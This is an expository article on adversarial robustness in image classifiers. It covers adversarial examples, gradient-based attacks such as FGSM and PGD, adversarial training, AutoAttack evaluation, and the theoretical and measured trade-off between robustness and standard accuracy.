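# Adversarial robustness and human-aligned features in neural networks

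## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. The problem was studied earlier in spam filtering and malware detection, but most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "dog" or "truck". In 2013 researchers found that they could make such classifiers fail by changing a picture so little that people did not notice. Others then developed ways to train classifiers to withstand these changes, and the internal workings of the resistant classifiers unexpectedly looked more meaningful to people. Researchers have since debated whether this brings the classifiers closer to human vision, and what ordinary classifiers rely on instead.

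### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 3,072 in total, and researchers usually rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The second-to-last layer produces the representation, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers called activations. The final layer computes only a weighted sum of the activations for each class, using that class's weights, and the network's answer is the class with the highest sum. The softmax function converts these sums, called logits, into probabilities.

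Standard training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each batch of training images, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Standard accuracy is the share of new, unmodified images that the trained network classifies correctly.

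Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels, with the weights held fixed. This input gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Displayed as an image, it shows where the classifier is most sensitive. An attacker can use it to choose small pixel changes that increase the loss.

Four image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Because ImageNet required a lot of computation, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used a smaller version called Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes into nine broad ones (dog, cat, frog,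 turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab, insect).

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They framed the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to an image that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its legal range. Solving this approximately was enough to make AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. The typical change was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

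Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. The same team covered MNIST digits with noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Changes computed for a specific network, about one-sixteenth the size of that noise, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for transferability, the tendency of examples made for one model to fool other, separately trained models. To test whether the errors were peculiar to one network's starting weights or training images, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained separate networks on each half. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly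 two-thirds, the error rose to 43%, while equally large noise still caused under 3% error. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half as the original network, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple mechanism for adversarial examples. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attacker can raise it by moving each value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels although no value changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ε of 8/255 raises the score by about $96m$, as much as moving 96 values with average-sized weights from one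 end of their range to the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums over short distances that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Their fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At an ε of 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

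### Budgets and projected gradient descent

No classifier can withstand an unlimited attacker, because changing each pixel value by up to half its range is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey square. A claim of robustness therefore has to state a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move only one value by half its range, or move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over two steps each.

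The customary perturbation budgets are now ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public ranking that uses these budgets. Older papers often used other values (Tsipras and colleagues trained their ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models at 4/255), so robustness figures from two papers are comparable only if the budgets match.

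The budget is a rough proxy for the human judgement that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees preserves its content but changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ budget excludes that kind of change.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard way to search for adversarial examples within a perturbation budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

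1. Start from the original image $x$ and add random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for the correct label $y$.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit (this is the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

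In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection onto the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For an ℓ2 budget, each step instead follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer uses the same procedure but lowers the loss for that label.

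PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, and that a network that resists PGD would therefore resist them too.

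### Training on the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried mixing attacked images into training. This cut their MNIST network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% and 90.4% error in two versions). They also noticed that the adversarially trained network's weights had become more localised and interpretable, an effect that later drew much attention. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, a network trained on one-step attacks can overfit to the narrow set of images they produce and show no robustness against PGD.

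Their own formulation puts the attack inside the definition of the goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ within the budget $\mathcal{S}$ that causes the highest loss for a given image and weights θ, and the outer minimization chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights, replaces each image with its attacked version while keeping the correct label, and takes an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem shows that this step reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the loss on attacked images still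 fell steadily in the experiments. With seven PGD steps per batch, adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

PGD training also requires a larger network. Small networks that could learn MNIST well under standard training assigned every digit to the same class under PGD training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made their network ten times wider and trained it at ℓ∞ 8/255, reaching 87.3% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack within the budget, was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. In this literature, a robust model is one with substantial robust accuracy at a stated budget, usually produced by this kind of training.

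Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy at a far larger budget of 0.3, but MNIST is an easy case because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier can remove a small perturbation by rounding. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that adding a rounding layer alone was almost enough to match the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1.

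### Why the attack has to be strong

The same CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 56.1%, 50.0% or 45.8%, depending on the attack used to test it. Accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an image that survives one attack may fall to a better one. Many proposed defences had looked good because they were tested against attacks that were too weak.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed part of the overestimation of robustness to PGD itself. Its fixed step size is often poorly suited to the network. Worse, when a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero and may become exactly zero in computer arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the logits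 by a large constant has this effect without changing any classification. One CIFAR-10 model they tested kept 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack on the usual loss, but only 40.22% against their full set of attacks.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a ratio of logits that rescaling doesn't change. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with the same settings. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. One model fell from 31.4% to zero. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and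 colleagues dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and adversarial training and its variants proved the most reliable defence. AutoAttack is still the accepted test. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under it.

### Explanations before 2019

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity, and likened classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on natural images but fail elsewhere. Schmidt and colleagues attributed them to a lack of data. In a simple two-class problem with $d$ input values, they proved that one training example can suffice for an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples (up to a logarithmic factor), whatever the learning method. Others proposed high-dimensional geometry as the cause. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues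 (2018) trained networks to tell two concentric spheres apart and found adversarial examples close to most points even when the error rate was below one in ten million. They proved that in $n$ dimensions any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the sphere is vulnerable to perturbations of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Geometry cannot be the full explanation, since adversarial training works to a degree, and the measurements on real datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) support the same conclusion.

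These accounts all assume that something has gone wrong, whether in the model, the sample or the space. They are often summarised as treating the vulnerability as a defect of the model, but that description fits the first account best. Schmidt and colleagues expressly denied that adversarial examples must reflect a shortcoming of particular methods, and the geometric proofs apply to any classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) broke with the shared assumption by proposing that networks are responding to patterns that really predict the label.

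### What "human-aligned" has meant

Tsipras and colleagues described the input gradients of adversarially trained networks as "significantly more human-aligned" than those of standard networks. They meant that the gradients look meaningful when displayed as images, tracing the object's edges and outlines, while a standard network's gradients look like static. The evidence for this is people's visual judgment of these images.

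Other researchers use "aligned" to mean that a network's choices agree with people's. They have people and networks classify or compare the same images, then count how often the answers match and check whether both make the same mistakes. Neuroscientists also use the word to describe how well a network predicts brain activity. They record from the visual system of an animal or person viewing images, often from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the primate visual system that supports object recognition, and then measure how well the network's activations predict the recordings.

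People and robust networks both ignore tiny pixel changes, and Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that robust networks should therefore be closer to human vision. But this shared insensitivity doesn't show that they are alike in other ways. A network could have input gradients that neatly outline a dog and still mistake dogs for cats in photographs that people classify easily.

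## A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers usually classify fewer unmodified photographs correctly than ordinary ones do. The cause could be too little data, networks that are too small, or a poor training method, and in each case better engineering would eventually remove the loss. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a loss can also be unavoidable by inventing a classification task, simple enough to analyse by hand, in which robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. Their analysis also introduced the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which is central to most of the later debate.

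### The task

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The input is a list of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The first number equals the label with probability $p$, which Tsipras and colleagues suggest thinking of as 0.95. Each of the other $d$ numbers is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is $\eta$ for one label and $-\eta$ for the other. Since $\eta$ is small, the two distributions overlap almost completely.

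When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for $x_1$.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.06$ can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, a small shift compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features then has mean $-0.03y$ and the same standard deviation of 0.01 as before, so accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same budget can only move $x_1$ from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues therefore call $x_1$ a robust feature and the others non-robust.

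The attacker can do this without access to the classifier, knowing only whether each weak feature correlates positively or negatively with the label. Any other classifier that combines the weak features will fail on the same altered inputs, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

The most accurate classifier uses both kinds of feature, weighting each by the strength of its evidence. In the example, $x_1$ contributes odds of 19 to 1, while the average typically contributes odds of tens of millions to one, so the average nearly always determines the prediction. This classifier reaches about 99.95% accuracy, and the attack cuts it to about 0.6%.

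### Why every accurate classifier fails

Theorem 2.1 extends this to all classifiers, whatever their form. If a classifier's standard accuracy on the task is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only $x_1$.

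The proof uses an attacker who shifts each weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label, which gives those features exactly the distribution they would have if that label were correct. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of unmodified inputs. In 5% of these inputs, $x_1$ is wrong and contradicts the weak features. Even if all the classifier's mistakes fall within that 5%, it gets at least four in five of those inputs right, by following the weak features instead of $x_1$.

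Under attack, the 95% of inputs whose $x_1$ is correct look just like those contradictory ones. The classifier sides with the weak features at least four times in five, and now it is wrong each time it does so. It therefore gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, which is 19%. (The inputs whose $x_1$ was wrong to begin with could add to this only if the classifier made some of its mistakes elsewhere, and the full proof shows that such a trade never raises the total.)

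### What adversarial training changes

The second theorem (2.2) describes what training finds for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to put each example on the correct side of its boundary and some distance from it. The theorem requires $p \le 0.975$ and $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ must be at least 0.04, slightly more than in the example above. Minimising the ordinary loss then gives standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% against a budget of $2\eta$. Minimising the worst-case loss gives standard and robust accuracy of $p$, and the classifier keeps that accuracy against any budget below 1.

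Ordinary training gives all the weak features the same weight because they are interchangeable. The mean of their pooled signal is four standard deviations from zero, and the optimum gives this signal at least as much weight as $x_1$, so it determines nearly every prediction. The argument requires the limit on $p$ because, if $x_1$ were almost never wrong, the loss from relying on it would be too small for the argument to hold.

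For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weak feature with weight $w$ raises that score by $\eta w$ on average, but an attack lowers it by at least $2\eta w$, so adversarial training gives the feature no weight at the optimum. With weight $w$, the feature $x_1$ raises the score by $0.9w$ on average when $p$ is 0.95, far more than an attack with small ε lowers it. Roughly, a feature gets weight only if its average correlation with the label exceeds ε.

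Tsipras and colleagues looked for this threshold in a real but easy problem, using a linear classifier to separate handwritten fives from sevens at a perturbation budget of 0.2. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a cut-off. Ordinary training restricted to a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than adversarial training on all of them, and admitting more pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. This pattern matches the theory, but the reported accuracies are less trustworthy, because the adversarially trained classifier's test accuracy is listed as higher under attack (74.65%) than without one (70.05%), which cannot happen.

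### Where the inevitability comes from

More data would not help in this task. Schmidt and colleagues had described problems in which a robust and accurate classifier exists and a learner can find it with enough training data. Here, no classifier is both very accurate and robust, so even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would face the same cap.

Tsipras and colleagues also chose to make $x_1$, the only robust feature, wrong 5% of the time. As $p$ approaches 1, the bound loosens until it rules out nothing, and with $p = 1$ the sign of $x_1$ would be a perfect classifier that no perturbation budget below 1 could change. Whether the result carries over to real tasks therefore depends on whether they resemble the case $p < 1$. The obvious reason to doubt that they do is that people seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly.

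Tsipras and colleagues disputed the premise that humans are perfect classifiers, writing in their 2019 conference paper that no concrete evidence supported it. People make mistakes on image benchmarks, and machines do better on some of them, possibly by relying on brittle patterns that people are insensitive to. The conference abstract stated that "there exists an inherent tension" between robustness and accuracy, but a later version of the paper changed this to "there may exist".

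### Tasks where a robust and accurate classifier exists

Neither a loss of accuracy under adversarial training nor the fragility of an ordinary classifier necessarily means that the task forces a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues sketched a task with two features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but minimising any standard loss fails to find it. The second feature predicts the label, but an attacker can flip it. Using any predictive feature lowers a standard loss, so the learned boundary tilts to use this one. Adversarial training forces the classifier to ignore the second feature, which it can do in this task without losing accuracy.

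*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) later proved a similar result for two-layer neural networks. In some settings, an idealised form of gradient descent produces a fragile network even though a robust one would classify the same training set correctly. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) worked out what such a network learns. The inputs fall into $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each class contains several clusters, and the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. A network with one hidden neuron per cluster would classify almost perfectly and withstand ℓ2 perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. Gradient descent instead makes every neuron for a class learn the average of that class's centres. The resulting network is just as accurate on clean inputs, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can make it misclassify, because a small push against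 the averaged direction weakens the evidence from all the clusters at once.

In this setting, more detailed labels solve the problem. When Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the cluster and not only the class, gradient descent found the robust solution. They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A network trained on the ten original labels resisted attacks on the two-way classification better than one trained on the two merged labels.

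This remedy offers little help with photographs, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels and still lose most of their accuracy under attack. The proof also assumes that $d$ grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters suggests billions of dimensions. Li and colleagues did not claim that this condition was necessary, and a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging.

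### Robustness and simplicity

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, started from a premise that Tsipras and colleagues had questioned, that people appear to classify images robustly and so a robust classifier exists. The paper suggests that this classifier may be more complicated than the ones researchers train.

Nakkiran's first example resembles the task above with its strong feature removed. Every input value is $+y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. With 40,000 such values, the sum has a mean of $800y$ and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. Random noise of up to ½ on each value mostly cancels in the sum, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ½ can push every value the same way and move the sum by 20,000. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier is robust here. But rounding each value to the nearer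 of $+1$ and $-1$ before adding undoes the attack, so the sign of the sum is as accurate under attack as without one.

Among simple classifiers that add up a subset of the values, accuracy and robustness trade off much as they do for Tsipras and colleagues. Using more values makes the classifier more accurate but less robust. Someone who tried only these classifiers might well conclude that the task imposes the trade-off.

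Nakkiran conceded that rounding is a trick, so the second example rules it out. The input is a string of random bits $z$ plus one extra number, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is so irregular that any program needs time exponential in the length of $z$ to guess its value noticeably better than chance. The extra number is ε if $g(z) = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Without an attack, a trivial classifier can read the label off the extra number and never be wrong. An attacker with budget ε can erase that number, and then a classifier can only find the label by computing $g$. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it would take exponentially long to run.

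Nakkiran offered the examples as proof of possibility, and nobody supposes that classifying photographs involves functions this hard. Some evidence does suggest, however, that robust classifiers may need to be more complex. Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks failed at adversarial training where larger ones succeeded. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports a toy problem in which three ordinarily trained networks drew much simpler boundaries than robustness required. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, was far more robust. Limited capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the toy result, because one of the networks had 1,000 neurons in each layer, and standard training gives a network no reason to learn a more intricate boundary once a simple one fits.

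### Unrestricted classifiers and small budgets

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) allows classifiers of any complexity and compares the decision boundary of the most accurate possible classifier with that of the classifier that minimises error under attack. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. The paper interprets this to mean that the tradeoff for robustness is precisely limited when the class of classifiers is flexible enough. This seems at first to settle the matter in Nakkiran's favour.

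They also mistakenly describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a statement about linear classifiers. Its proof covers every classifier, so flexibility alone cannot reconcile the two results.

What reconciles them is the size of the budget. Morris and colleagues hold the distribution fixed and bound the cost in terms of ε, so the bound is informative when ε is small. Theorem 2.1 applies only when ε is at least $2\eta$, the full distance between the two classes' means on each weak feature. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 0.003 and not 0.06 would move the average only from 0.03 to 0.027, and the averaging classifier would still be right about 99.7% of the time. (Strictly, the geometric theorem does not cover the task at all, because it assumes that inputs vary continuously and $x_1$ takes only two values. Blurring $x_1$ slightly would fix that without weakening Theorem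 2.1.)

The geometric result has two further limits when applied to images. It measures accuracy by the distance between boundaries, and a slightly displaced boundary can still misclassify many inputs if many lie close to it. Its version for finite training sets also requires a number of examples that grows like $1/\varepsilon$ raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of dimensions. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that number has thousands of digits.

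### From invented distributions to photographs

Theorem 2.1 gives a counterexample to the claim that enough data, computing power and ingenuity will always produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It also provides a mechanism for the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Researchers can look for the consequences of this mechanism in real networks, such as reliance on many weak patterns and attacks that transfer between models.

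This constructed task cannot show that robustness must also reduce accuracy on photographs. That would require knowing how accurate a classifier of photographs could be if it used only patterns that survive the attack, which is the counterpart of $p$. Tsipras and colleagues could choose $p$ because they defined the data distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of photographs of dogs. Human eyesight gives a rough lower limit on this accuracy, since a person shown an attacked photograph of a dog at the usual budgets still sees a dog. But we cannot tell from it whether the last few percentage points on a benchmark depend on patterns that people never use.

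An accuracy loss measured on real images could therefore come from the task itself, from too little data, or from classifiers that are too simple. As researchers add data and capacity, the loss should shrink towards zero if a lack of either caused it, and level off above zero if the images themselves impose it. The matter was still unsettled in July 2026, when Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, used the task described above to illustrate the trade-off and listed among the field's open questions whether robust training can avoid losing useful non-robust features.

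## The accuracy cost in real image classifiers

The pattern that the invented task explains also appears with real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on growing portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, some by standard and some by adversarial training, and compared their accuracy on unmodified test images. With few training images, the adversarially trained classifiers were more accurate, most clearly on MNIST. One can see adversarial training as a kind of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images so that the network learns to ignore the alteration, and which helps most when images are scarce. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and past a certain size the adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate than the standard ones.

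Trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the ordinary network reached 92.20% standard accuracy. Adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 reduced this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. (On MNIST, a budget of 0.1 caused no loss.) At 8/255, replacing half of each batch with unmodified images raised standard accuracy by five points but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. These results suggest that more data would not remove the loss only if 50,000 images is already a large training set, and later experiments used several thousand times as many.

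### The size of the gap

Papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary counterpart, so Bunzel looked up that figure for nearly every adversarially trained model in RobustBench. Where a published figure exists for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design, the robust models are less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. Compared with the best ordinary model of any design, the average gaps are 12.0, 7.7, 29.5 and 17.9 points, in the same order.

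Bunzel's other averages, which allow looser matches between designs, are less reliable for CIFAR-100. The leading robust network on CIFAR-100 has 75.13% standard accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. Bunzel uses that same figure for this kind of network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The ImageNet gap may instead be too small, since many of its baselines come from older training recipes that newer ones have beaten.

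These averages include many old models, and the best ones do better. The network that now ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel ranks a modified copy of this network first, at 75.28% robust accuracy. The copy has an extra step that flattens small variations in the activations, which also makes it hard for an attack to compute useful gradients. When testers gave the attack a smooth approximation of that step, the copy's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%.

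On ImageNet, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison uses the same extra step, and further attacks may lower its score too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more robust network with about one billion weights, but does not report the accuracy of the same network trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Robust network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of an ordinary network of similar design | Best ordinary model |
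|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (RobustBench) | 75.22% | 42.66% | 80.75% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with the extra step (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 83.12% (median of Bunzel's matched designs) | 91.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% | none reported | 91.00% |

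The two numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth in layers and a multiplier for its width. The table's CIFAR-10 comparison favors the robust network, which trained on some 300 million synthetic images, while the ordinary one had only CIFAR-10's own. The robust network is about one point less accurate, which is a small loss given that the ordinary network's robust accuracy is 0.0%. But an ordinary network trained on the same images would presumably score above 94.78%, and we would need to know how far above to measure the full loss.

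### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Part of the gap is a choice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds: images that it gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

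$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second penalises the difference, measured by KL divergence, between the network's class probabilities on the original image and those on the perturbed image $x'$ where they differ most. It does not use the correct label. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy against twenty steps of PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

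Under the stricter AutoAttack, RobustBench reports 53.08% robust accuracy for the second network, which was trained with TRADES. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained has the same design and reaches 87.14% standard and 44.04% robust accuracy, so TRADES seems to add nine points of robust accuracy and lose two points of standard accuracy. Much of that gain turned out to depend on when training stops. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) showed that robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. Plain adversarial training that stopped near the peak reached 85.34% standard and 53.42% robust accuracy, though with a network twice as wide.

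Work in 2026 has looked for cases where adversarial training lowers accuracy without improving robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the full perturbation budget can make it misclassify. Training on these images with that smaller perturbation, or with none, barely changed the network's robustness, and the smaller perturbation also raised its standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on all the other images severely damaged robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore seems to lose some accuracy by using full-strength attacks on images where they add little robustness.

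In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found that 5% of the weights in a network pretrained on ImageNet received about two-thirds of the total gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Updating only such high-gradient weights gave more robustness than updating all the weights in one of three network designs, and nearly as much in the other two. Their networks remain far below the record, and RobustBench has no model newer than 2024.

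### Too few examples

The sample-size result of Schmidt and colleagues explains low robust accuracy, but it doesn't by itself explain why the same network should also do worse on unmodified images. Their experiments on real datasets showed the same kind of shortfall in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can fit nearly all the attacked training images and still fail on more than half of the attacked test images.

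In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues studied linear regression in a setting where one model is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the task itself forces no tradeoff. They proved that adding perturbed examples to the training set can still raise the error on unmodified inputs, even if every added example has its exactly correct label.

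A toy case shows how a correctly labelled example can raise a model's error. Suppose that the true rule is $y = 2x_1$, and that a second input, $x_2$, has no effect on $y$. Both inputs are zero throughout a small training set, so the smallest weights that fit the data are both zero. Now add one perturbed example, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, with its correct label of 2. The smallest weights that fit it are 1 and 1. If $x_1$ varies little in new data (variance 0.1) and $x_2$ varies a lot (variance 1), the mean squared error rises from 0.4 to 1.1, because the model now responds to $x_2$. With enough training data, the weights would have to be 2 and 0, and the added example would not raise the error.

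This account implies that more training data would remove the loss of accuracy, and the extra data need no human labels. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label many unlabelled images, and then trains adversarially on all the images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression, this procedure improves robustness without increasing error on unperturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy on both unperturbed and adversarial images compared with adversarial training alone.

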